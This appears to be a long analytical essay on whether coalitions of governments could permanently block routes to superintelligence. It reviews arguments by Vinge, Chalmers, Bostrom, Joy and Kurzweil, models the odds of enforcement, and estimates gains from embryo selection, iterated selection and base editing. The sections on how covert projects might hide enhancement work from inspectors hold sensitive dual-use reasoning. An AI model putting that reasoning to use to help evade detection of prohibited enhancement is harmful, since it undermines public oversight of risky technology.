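# Could Governments Acting Together Block the Routes to Superintelligence?

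## The claim that governments could only postpone superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, whatever it is made of. Philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have argued since at least the 1990s about whether governments could stop people from creating one if they thought it too dangerous. Many of these writers think a ban would only slow the work, and that somebody would finish it later, perhaps in secret. Others think a ban might hold if enough states backed it with laws, money and armed force.

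How far beyond human intelligence a system must be to count as superintelligent is partly a choice of definition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In an early essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. These groups can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Without this exclusion, a ban on superintelligence would also outlaw existing organizations that governments have no wish to stop.

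A route is a technical way of reaching superintelligence, and the literature discusses four at length. Artificial intelligence means building or training a machine that thinks, without copying any particular brain. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Brain–computer interfaces pass signals directly between a brain and a computer so that the pair might think better than the brain alone. Genetic enhancement means raising human intelligence by choosing among embryos or by changing their DNA.

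Suppose a coalition of states bans one of these routes and enforces the ban. If nobody completes the route for as long as the coalition wishes, the ban is a lasting block. If the ban eventually fails, it has achieved a delay, which is the extra time before somebody completes the route. A ban that has held for forty years could be either, so no finite record can refute the claim that bans only delay. Anyone who makes that claim should therefore estimate when the ban will fail.

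A covert project is work on a prohibited route that its participants hide from the coalition. The obstacles it faces depend greatly on who runs it. A private group has to hide from its own country's police, buy equipment on open markets and keep its staff quiet without any legal power over them. A government can fund a large programme from a secret budget, put it on a military site and refuse entry to inspectors. It still has to hide the programme from foreign intelligence services and risk other states' response if they find out. Evidence that police can catch private groups therefore does little to show whether a coalition can restrain a state.

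### Competition and the limits of prevention

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and human models of the future stop working. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. He expected the work to go on even if all the governments of the world understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". In his view, the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, whether economic, military or even artistic, is so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

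Vinge allowed that the event might be impossible, but he denied that governments could block it if it was possible. He described a 1992 workshop at which a minority of participants conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people supposed. In that case, the machines of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off without the runaway ever beginning.

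Vinge's argument is strongest against a country that abstains alone, because then there is a "someone else". It is less clear who that would be once every government is afraid. It might be a state that breaks its word or a private group, and Vinge did not say which. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the rest of his essay, which held that a superhuman machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that attempts to confine it would fail. A government that believed this would gain nothing by building one first. The argument survives this objection because Vinge attached the competitive advantage to "every advance in automation" rather than to the last one alone. Each advance brings its own benefit, so nobody has to want superintelligence for it to arrive, and the last advance may surprise even the researchers who make it. Vinge imagined them protesting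 that they were only adjusting some parameters. A coalition that allowed the profitable advances and banned only the last would face much less resistance, but it would need to know which advance was the last.

Chalmers was more cautious. He set out his argument in three steps so that critics could attack its premises one by one. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that greater-than-human AI will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each step is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as disinclination, where people do not want to go on, and "active prevention". He thought it entirely possible that somebody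 would actively prevent the development of human-level or greater AI, "perhaps by legal, financial, and military means". His only reservation was that it was "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely".

Chalmers's claim is much weaker than Vinge's, and writers who cite the two together tend to blur the difference. Chalmers judged motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any. His timescale is also very loose, since by "before long" he meant within centuries. A prohibition that lasted eighty years and then collapsed would be consistent with his conclusion, though it would matter a great deal to everyone alive during that time.

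In a footnote, Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race, and that by this reasoning the US government would see Chinese AI of greater than human level as a far greater risk than its own. The footnote is weak evidence. It gives one audience's opinion, from more than fifteen years ago, about what one country would do by itself, and nobody seems to have asked what would happen if the foreign power were willing to stop too. Still, officials do use this kind of reasoning, and any coalition would have to overcome it among its own members.

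Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original article in *The Singularity: A Reply*. One commentator, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had suggested building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat cleverer than people that would detect and prevent further attempts to build such systems until the risks were better understood. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time the nanny was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary system one level higher. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this problem, but he doubted that the world could coordinate on that scale, and he feared that "just one rogue breakaway project" might leave things worse than if nobody had tried. Elsewhere in the reply he went further than he had in 2010, writing that as technology progresses, it is probably inevitable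 that someone will produce a greater-than-human AI outside any confinement.

People who call superintelligence inevitable usually rely on a general belief about technology, which Bostrom (2009) stated explicitly in *The Future of Humanity*. His Technological Completion Conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He proposed that this would happen even without a determined effort, because general progress in instruments and understanding makes a neglected technology easier to develop every year, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. On this account, a coalition enforcing a ban would have to suppress larger projects at first and ever smaller ones later.

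Bostrom said that the conjecture is not a tautology and named two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. A lasting block on superintelligence would be a case of the second kind, so citing the conjecture as proof that no such block is possible assumes what is in dispute. The conjecture does contribute the mechanism of falling difficulty, but that is an empirical matter and may work differently for genetics than for computing.

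### Giving up the technology, or driving it underground

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping. He gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, and expanded it into a cover story for Wired magazine the following April. In the talk, he said that the twentieth century's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large-scale activity, such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The coming technologies were much more likely to be small, portable and within the reach of small groups, which he said made them inherently harder to control and therefore more dangerous.

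Joy drew a policy from this in the Wired article. The journalist Douglas Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) could make humans an endangered species, and that he called for public discussion of the risks and even voluntary relinquishment of research in these areas. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, read him as asking everyone in the world to limit the development of such technologies. In his reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, More dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

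The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a fuller answer. He had helped alert Joy to the dangers and often defended Joy's technical forecasts against sceptics, but in *Promise + Peril* (2000) he rejected Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a long trend towards smaller devices, advanced by many projects with different goals, so nobody could switch it off like a single programme. Giving up such fields, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that abandoning broad areas of technology would only push them underground, where development would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Kurzweil used almost the same words in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

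The long-standing argument that a ban would drive research underground assumes that development there would continue "unimpeded", as Kurzweil wrote without defending the claim. Hidden researchers would certainly escape regulation, but they would also lose most of what makes research fast: open publication, large budgets, customers, trained recruits, and equipment they can order without explaining themselves. A ban would leave only a few capable people at work, making little progress, if those losses are severe, but if they are slight, Kurzweil is right and the ban only changes who develops superintelligence. His essay gives no example of a technology that flourished underground, so it doesn't establish how severe the losses would be.

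Kurzweil supported some prohibitions, though people often quote him as if he opposed them all. He accepted that relinquishment "at the right level" is part of a responsible answer to real dangers, and he said that he and Joy disagreed only about its granularity. His examples were narrow. One was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build physical devices able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating devices that carry their own replication code, so that each device would have to fetch the code from a secure central server. He also wanted regulatory bodies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

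Where a ban on superintelligence would fall on this scale depends on how it is drafted. A ban on AI research, or on human genetics, is as broad as anything Joy asked for and would face all of Kurzweil's objections. A ban on systems above a specified level that left medicine and ordinary software alone looks much more like the guidelines he approved. It would preserve most of the economic rewards and remove much of the motive to work in secret. But legal research would also bring researchers closer to the banned level, leaving a covert project with less to do.

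Joy was alarmed because he thought small groups could use these technologies, but that is also the best reason to expect a ban to fail. If small groups can use them, relinquishment works only when practically everyone joins in, and voluntary commitments are a weak way to achieve that.

### Many routes

Another argument rests on the number of possible routes to superintelligence. Vinge listed four: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought having several routes was a reason to be confident that superintelligence would arrive. According to *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise argued that the many possible paths let us be more confident of getting there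 eventually.

Both men were thinking mainly of technical obstacles. If it turned out that machines cannot think, better brains might still be possible, and the reasons why one project fails need not touch the other. To turn this into an argument about bans, one can put in some numbers. Suppose a coalition prohibits three routes and each prohibition has a probability of 0.8 of holding. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

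0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

If a coalition has a 0.8 chance of blocking each of three routes, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of blocking all three is about 0.51. With a fourth route, the chance drops to 0.41. For a 90% chance of blocking three routes, each prohibition would need about a 0.965 chance of success.

The calculation is correct, but it makes the strong assumption that the three prohibitions hold or fail independently. If each has a 0.8 chance of holding and nothing is assumed about how they are connected, the chance that all three hold can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the prohibitions fail only together, and 0.4 if no two ever fail together, because the three 0.2 chances of failure then add up to 0.6.

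Failures would probably come together, because the same governments would enforce all three prohibitions. A war or a change of regime that broke up the coalition would open every route at once. Suppose the coalition survives with probability 0.85, each prohibition holds with probability 0.94 while it survives, and none holds if it collapses. Each route taken alone still has about a 0.8 chance of staying blocked, but the chance that all three do is now about 0.71.

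Progress on one route can also speed up another, so a route that the coalition leaves open can make it harder to keep a different one closed. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom expected that work on brain emulation would probably lead to AI with elements borrowed from biology before it produced even a crude emulation. He also expected that people with enhanced intelligence would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner.

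Displacement has the opposite effect. When a coalition closes one route, some of the money and talent will move to another, so success on one route makes failure on another more likely. This lowers the joint probability towards 0.4. It is hard to say how strong the effect would be. Investors can move funds much faster than machine-learning engineers can retrain as geneticists.

There may also be fewer separate routes than the list suggests. One participant in the reading group objected that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". He argued that organisations, enhanced people and brain–computer interfaces all have limits, and that only digital minds have a realistic chance of going far beyond anything that exists now. Chalmers had similarly argued that enhancement that keeps a biological core is likely to be at best a first stage, because living tissue is slow and the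 brain's architecture imposes limits. Bostrom agreed that the ultimate limits of machines lie far above those of any cortex. If they are right, several of the routes reach superintelligence only through digital minds. A coalition that could monitor advanced computing would then be watching a step that most routes depend on, though people made cleverer through genetics might become very good at evading the monitoring.

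### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in hand, one can write out the case for "only a delay":

1. At least one route to superintelligence is technically feasible.
2. However long the prohibition lasts, someone will want to pursue that route.
3. A small hidden group can complete it.
4. Detection will eventually fail.

Therefore a prohibition can postpone superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

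The argument is incomplete. Its conclusion follows only if the people running a single project want to continue, are able to, and escape notice, all at the same time. That is less likely than each condition being true of somebody somewhere. Kurzweil's terrorists have the motive but may not have the skill. A leading laboratory has the skill, but its location is publicly known.

Different evidence bears on each premise. The evidence on feasibility comes from laboratory research into how much intelligence genetic selection can add, how much of a brain researchers have emulated, and what the best AI systems can do. The results will differ by route, and governments would not need to ban a route that does not work.

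Evidence about motive comes from how governments and firms act when restraint would put them at a disadvantage. Their budgets, and the record of states that gave up a weapon or a line of research they could have kept, are more informative than speeches. Vinge and the West Point audience took the motive for granted. Chalmers raises the possibility of disinclination, which becomes more plausible if people come to believe that nobody, including the winner, would control the result. Even then, the premise is hard to refute outright, because it holds if even one government or firm still has the motive.

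Whether a small group could finish the work depends on how much money, equipment, trained staff and time each route requires, and how fast those requirements shrink. Joy's contrast with uranium processing is the right test, because industrial plants are harder to hide than laboratory benches. Bostrom's mechanism implies that the requirements will eventually fall for every technology, but not how fast. A state's project would not have to be small, because a government can hide a large one.

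The last premise depends mostly on the word "eventually". If some covert project had a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the prohibition would have about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. Over an unlimited time it would be certain to fail, unless the yearly risk fell quickly enough. If better monitoring halved the risk every decade, for example, the prohibition would have about an 82% chance of never failing. The prospects of a lasting block therefore depend on whether better detection lowers the risk faster than falling requirements raise it.

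A project must also stay hidden until the work is finished. If the chance of discovery is one in five each year, a three-year project finishes undetected about half the time, and a ten-year project about 11% of the time. The record of inspectorates and intelligence services in finding secret weapons programmes is the nearest thing to direct evidence about these odds, but it is biased because it omits any programme that nobody found.

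## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Some companies already offer to tell IVF patients which of their embryos is likely to grow into the most intelligent child. This is the mildest form of genetic enhancement. Stronger forms would repeat the selection over several generations in a laboratory, or rewrite an embryo's DNA directly. One can roughly estimate how many IQ points each method would add, and so how close it would come to superintelligence.

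### How embryo selection works

An IVF clinic gives a woman hormones so that her ovaries ripen many eggs at once. Doctors collect and fertilise the eggs, and the embryos grow in an incubator for five or six days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would become the placenta, and freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the DNA in the samples. A company uses that DNA to calculate a polygenic score for each embryo. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic thaws it and transfers it to the womb.

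A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. At each of many places in the genome, they check whether people with one version do slightly better than people with another. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. If x is the number of copies of a variant that an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and b is the estimated effect of one copy, the score is

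b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Embryos from the same couple have different scores because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. The benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing at random, is

expected gain = E(n) × s.

E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0 for one embryo, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. The other term, s, is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the couple's embryos, in IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, set s at 7.5 points, so the expected gain from selecting the best of ten embryos is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

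A spread of 7.5 points is optimistic. Test designers scale IQ to have a standard deviation of 15, which makes the variance 225. Suppose that the summed effects of genetic variants account for half of that, or 112.5. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay critical of the industry, explains that the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. That leaves 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. The example therefore assumes a score that captures all of these effects without error. If a score captures only a share R² of the variance in IQ, the spread is

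s = 15 × √(R² / 2).

### What the present scores can do

The most accurate genetic score for intelligence with published results belongs to an embryo-screening company. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to see whether the sibling with the higher score also did better on a reasoning test. A difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations in the test result. The test has only 13 questions, and people who retake it often get a rather different result. When the researchers corrected for this noise, the figure rose to 0.456. Adding an American sample of 736 pairs brought the combined estimate to 0.448.

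Scores vary less among siblings than among unrelated people, by a factor of √2. The spread of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos is therefore 15 × 0.448 / √2, or about 4.75 points. Selecting the best of ten embryos gives an expected gain of about 7.3 points, or 5.8 without the correction for noise.

| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Gain with a spread of 7.5 | Gain with a spread of 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
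| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 |

Most couples would gain less than this. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and the chosen embryo may fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents start with the top-ranked embryo and work down, the expected gain from ten embryos drops from 7.3 IQ points to about 5.3. Parents also care about health, and Genomic Prediction and Herasight, two companies discussed in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, help customers judge which embryo is healthiest overall. A couple who gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait would gain about 5.2 IQ points, even if the first transfer succeeded.

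Nobody outside the company can check how accurate its score is, because the company treats the details of the algorithm as a trade secret. All three reviewers of the validation study asked for those details at first, and one recommended rejection without them. The journal published the study anyway, and its editors acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the score's predictive power. The researchers repeated their analysis with a weaker score built from public data, which supports their methods but doesn't confirm the accuracy they reported for the company's score.

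Independent estimates of the best possible result vary, mostly because they assume different values of R². *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost–benefit analysis based on the state of the art in 2016–2017, assumed that common variants could explain at least 33% of the variance and found a ceiling of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. The critical essay used a later study of siblings, which put the limit at 14%, and found a ceiling of about 6 points. It noted that one person's results on tests taken thirty days apart differ by 8 points on average. The public scores it could use explained only 4.9% of the variance, which gives 3.6 points under the formula. The company's uncorrected result is close to the essay's ceiling, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to correct for noisy tests. Correcting seems reasonable, since parents care more about ability than about one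 morning's test result, but the gain is under 10 points either way.

Another criticism is that the scores partly measure family environment. Parents who pass on favourable variants often provide a favourable home too, so a score built from unrelated people picks up both effects, and the family part doesn't help anyone choose between siblings. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that cognitive and educational traits, which polygenic scores predict best, also show the largest family effects. The company's score kept about 88% of its strength when its researchers compared siblings, so the criticism applies less to it than to older scores. Some results still have no good explanation. In one analysis of UK Biobank, the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same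 variants in the parents. The critical essay takes this as a sign of unknown confounding, since it is hard to believe that the same genes help a child and harm the child's upbringing.

In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) argues that substantial clinical uncertainty remains and that children may disappoint their parents' expectations, because their environment, the rest of their genome and their own choices also matter. He wants policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice, though they might eventually allow cautious use against serious diseases that appear late in life. He also expects demand to grow despite the uncertainty.

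Small average gains could still matter to a country. If every child came from the best of ten embryos and the gain were 7.3 IQ points, about three and a half times as many people would score above 145. The country would have many more capable scientists, though none would be smarter than the smartest people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, and that large effects could accumulate over several generations.

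### Many generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection is meant to fit those generations into a few years. Researchers would create embryos from several couples and pick the ones with the highest scores. They would grow stem cells from these embryos and turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm. They would then combine eggs and sperm from different lines to make new embryos and select again, with no children born until the last round.

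If researchers chose the best of ten in each of five rounds and the spread never shrank, the total gain would be about 58 points with Shulman and Bostrom's spread and 37 with the company's score. Both figures are upper limits, because selection uses up the variation it depends on and crossing a small number of lines leads to inbreeding. The polygenic score would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in it have no effect themselves and are only near ones that do, and each round of reproduction shuffles DNA and separates some of these pairs. Researchers would have to update the score by measuring the intelligence of people descended from the selected lines, but no such people would exist.

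The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred live mice from eggs made this way, but as of 2025 nobody had publicly reported making a usable human egg or sperm. Growing stem cells from a chosen human embryo is much easier, and laboratories do it routinely.

### Editing the embryo's DNA

Selection is limited to the combinations of variants that a couple happens to produce. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person's descendants can inherit the change. Raising intelligence noticeably would require many changes at once, which researchers call multiplex editing.

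Early attempts to edit human embryos used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Human embryos are bad at this repair. Brown's *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* describes a 2020 experiment in which Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried to remove a mutation that can cause blindness. The embryos repaired the gene properly only about half the time. In other cases, they lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome.

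Base editing is gentler because the editor nicks only one strand of DNA and chemically changes a single letter. On 1 June 2026, Egli's group posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. The group targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which make a form of haemoglobin normally found in the fetus. It chose these genes because other researchers had already studied how to edit them, and none of the work was about intelligence.

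When the team injected the editor as a finished protein, 61% of the 77 cells they examined had the intended PCSK9 change in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one and 16% had no change. Eight of 25 embryos injected this way just after fertilisation reached the later stages of development, and the team derived three lines of edited stem cells. When they injected RNA instructions for making the editor, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions. The base-edited embryos showed no large deletions at the target sites and no damage to the two target chromosomes, both of which were common after Cas9.

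Seven of the nine embryos the team checked for uniform editing were mosaics, meaning their cells did not all have the same edits. Mosaics are hard to test because a clinic samples the embryo's outer layer, while the fetus grows from the cells inside. Jerabek and colleagues think that avoiding mosaics will require editing about 5 to 12 hours after fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA. Unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome depended on the guide, the short piece of RNA that directs the editor to its target. The guide for PCSK9 produced almost none, but the guide for the haemoglobin genes led to edits at 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites. At the worst site, the editor had changed about 37% of the DNA the team read. The preprint called clinical use premature.

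Nature published the work, now peer reviewed, on 9 September. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* is less favourable than the preprint. Large deletions occurred after base editing, though much less often than with CRISPR, and Egli said that embryos cannot currently be edited safely for patients. The published title, as given in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer includes "without chromosomal alterations". However, the university reports that in some experiments the edit reached every cell of the embryo, so better timing may solve the problem of mosaicism.

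Raising intelligence would take far more edits than this. Suppose 10,000 variants account for half the variance in IQ, all with equal effects and each present in half of all chromosomes. One favourable copy would then add 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take 100 correct changes, and a gain of 100 points would take about 670. A few failed edits would hardly matter because each adds so little, but unwanted edits would matter. If each guide had only a 1% chance of causing a harmful change somewhere else, a set of 100 guides would have a 63% chance of causing at least one, and a set of 670 would almost certainly do so. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause the difference, because editing a neighbouring marker does nothing. The editor in the Columbia study can only change the DNA letter A to G, so it could not make all the edits needed.

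Brown argues that fear of engineered "superbabies" belongs to science fiction because so many genes affect intelligence. That is a fair description of what laboratories can do now, but they could learn to make more edits and to make them more accurately. One way around much of the difficulty is to edit stem cells in a dish, grow a colony from each edited cell, read its DNA and throw away every colony with a mistake. If a laboratory could then make eggs or sperm from a clean colony, the resulting embryos would not be mosaics. Learning to make eggs or sperm from stem cells would therefore make both large-scale editing and iterated selection much easier.

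### Whether this route reaches superintelligence

Ordinary embryo selection clearly doesn't lead to superintelligence. If two parents have an average IQ of 145, and we again assume that additive genetic effects account for half the variance, their children would average about 122, leaving aside the effects of their home. The children's average would be lower because part of the parents' advantage came from luck and circumstances that genes do not pass on. Using the company's score to choose the best of ten embryos would raise the average to about 130, still below the parents' average.

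Five rounds of iterated selection might produce people comparable with the brightest now alive, if the assumptions above held. Anything beyond that is extrapolation, because an IQ score describes a person's rank in a population. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, so nobody has any data on what it would mean. The simple model above has no upper limit until the variants run out, and it predicts an IQ of 1,600 for an embryo with two copies of all 10,000 favourable variants. This is better evidence that the model fails far from the average than that such a person could exist.

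The model works fairly well within the range of people who exist. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a straight-line relationship between genetic scores and cognitive outcomes, with no sign of a plateau. People three standard deviations above the mean on the score did about one to two standard deviations better than average in adulthood. But all of these people had inherited ordinary combinations of variants. A genome from the tenth round of selection would be unlike any of theirs, and variants that each help slightly in an ordinary brain might interfere with each other when thousands are combined.

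Side effects might also grow with the number of rounds. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that those with a genetic risk of autism one standard deviation higher scored about 1.4 IQ points higher at age 16. Selection for intelligence would therefore probably raise the genetic risk of autism a little. The paper also found hints that a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia went with lower spatial ability, but this result didn't survive correction for the number of tests. The company's own validation study found no substantial harmful side effects, and the research on polygenic g scores found almost no difference in behaviour problems between people with very high and very low scores. This evidence is reassuring about a gain of 7 points but means little for a gain of 100, since a side effect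 too small to detect after one round could become serious after ten. Animal breeders have moved chickens and dogs far outside the range of their ancestors, and some of those breeds have weak legs, strained hearts or trouble breathing.

Chalmers argues that a biological core limits enhancement. This is persuasive about speed, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and no known variant changes that by a large factor. It is less persuasive about quality of thought, since human and chimpanzee brains consist of much the same tissue and genetic changes produced the difference between them. Those changes took millions of years, though, and a polygenic score built from living humans contains no information about improvements that no human has. To outperform the best humans in nearly every field, even a person who thought far better than anyone else would have to master nearly every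 field in one lifetime. On balance, genetics looks capable of producing remarkable people, perhaps a few cleverer than anyone so far, but not a superintelligence in the sense used here. A large group of such people could speed up work on other routes, which is probably the main reason for a coalition to worry about genetic enhancement.

The help would come slowly, because an enhanced child would need twenty years or more to grow up and learn enough to do research, even if the laboratory finished every round of selection in months. If the first such embryos developed in 2035, the researchers would start work in the late 2050s. A careful programme would take longer still, because nobody could confirm the predicted gain until the first children were old enough to take reliable tests. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which faster machines design still faster ones, so that each cycle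 takes less time than the last. Genetic enhancement could not speed up in this way, because a cleverer generation of geneticists would still have to wait for the next one to grow up.

### What a state could see

Embryo selection needs clinics, embryos, genetic data and willing parents. The clinics are the easiest to watch, because IVF requires an operating room, an embryology laboratory, drugs and trained staff, and many countries license it. However, a clinic that selects for intelligence takes the same samples as one that tests for inherited disease, and the same DNA data can serve both purposes. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to find out how someone analyzed the data, possibly on a computer in another country.

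Embryos are easy to hide, since a small freezer holds thousands, but eggs are harder to obtain. Each one comes from a woman who has taken hormones and had a minor operation, so selecting among hundreds of embryos would take many donors. Once laboratories can make eggs from stem cells, a covert project would need few people besides its staff and the women who carried the final pregnancies.

Large-scale collection of genetic data is hard to hide, because a study of a million volunteers needs public recruitment and large institutions. The finished score is easy to hide, because it is a list of numbers that fits on a phone. A coalition could therefore slow the improvement of scores by restricting access to large databases, but it could not recall a score that others had already copied. Scores also work less well outside the population in which researchers developed them. The company's score kept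 about two-thirds of its effect in African Americans. A government that wanted an accurate score for a population with little data might have to build its own large database, which other states would probably notice.

Editing depends mainly on skill, and that skill is spreading. Nature Asia's *Base editing reveals essential factor in human embryogenesis* (2026) describes another use of base editing in human embryos, to study a gene that controls early development. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). A government can easily find these laboratories because they publish their work and answer to ethics committees, but their published methods are also available to people the government can't find.

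Few parents would be willing at first, though that might change quickly. In 2004, only 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then came to support it. A private project would have to recruit parents without attracting attention, and any of them could reveal the project. A government could recruit through its own hospitals or offer parents money and good schools.

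Genetic tests of the children might reveal an enhancement project, depending on the method. The PCSK9 edit in the Columbia study is not known to occur naturally, so a DNA test could identify a person who carried it. A child from embryo selection has only variants that the parents could have passed on anyway, so no test of that child alone could show that the embryo had been selected. Even if a coalition identified enhanced children, it could not undo the enhancement, and few governments would try to stop them from becoming scientists. Any prohibition would have to work before the children were born. Other states would have twenty years to prepare while the children grew up.

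## Brain emulation and brain–computer interfaces

Other states would have about twenty years to respond to genetically enhanced children, but almost no time to respond to a working emulation of a human brain, because its owners could copy it on the day it first ran. However, nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain, and emulating a human one would take far more equipment than selecting embryos does. Brain–computer interfaces already help some paralysed people, though they probably don't lead to superintelligence.

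### How emulation is supposed to work

The modern plan for whole brain emulation grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The organisers thought extrapolating from existing technology could be enough, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) then set out a roadmap.

Brain emulation has three steps. Technicians first scan a dead brain, which destroys it. They preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under a microscope. Next, software reconstructs the wiring by following each neuron from slice to slice and marking the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. People check the result for mistakes, which is called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome. Finally, programmers give each neuron equations for how it responds to its inputs,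 and a computer runs all the equations together.

A connectome is missing some of the numbers in those equations, such as how strong each synapse is or how fast a neuron recovers after firing. To set them, researchers also record the activity of living brains, which has turned out to be the hardest part.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) calls a model an emulation only if it reproduces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. It contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, the language model would probably invent one, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A ban on emulation would not need to cover the diary model, which is an ordinary AI system that imitates a person.

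### What researchers have mapped and recorded

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way in 2025 | about 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | tens of thousands |
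| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, partly proofread | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, 104 neurons proofread at first release | hundreds |

Mapping the wiring of brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Most of the saving came from software that traces neurons automatically, though people still spent 33 person-years proofreading the map of the fruit fly brain.

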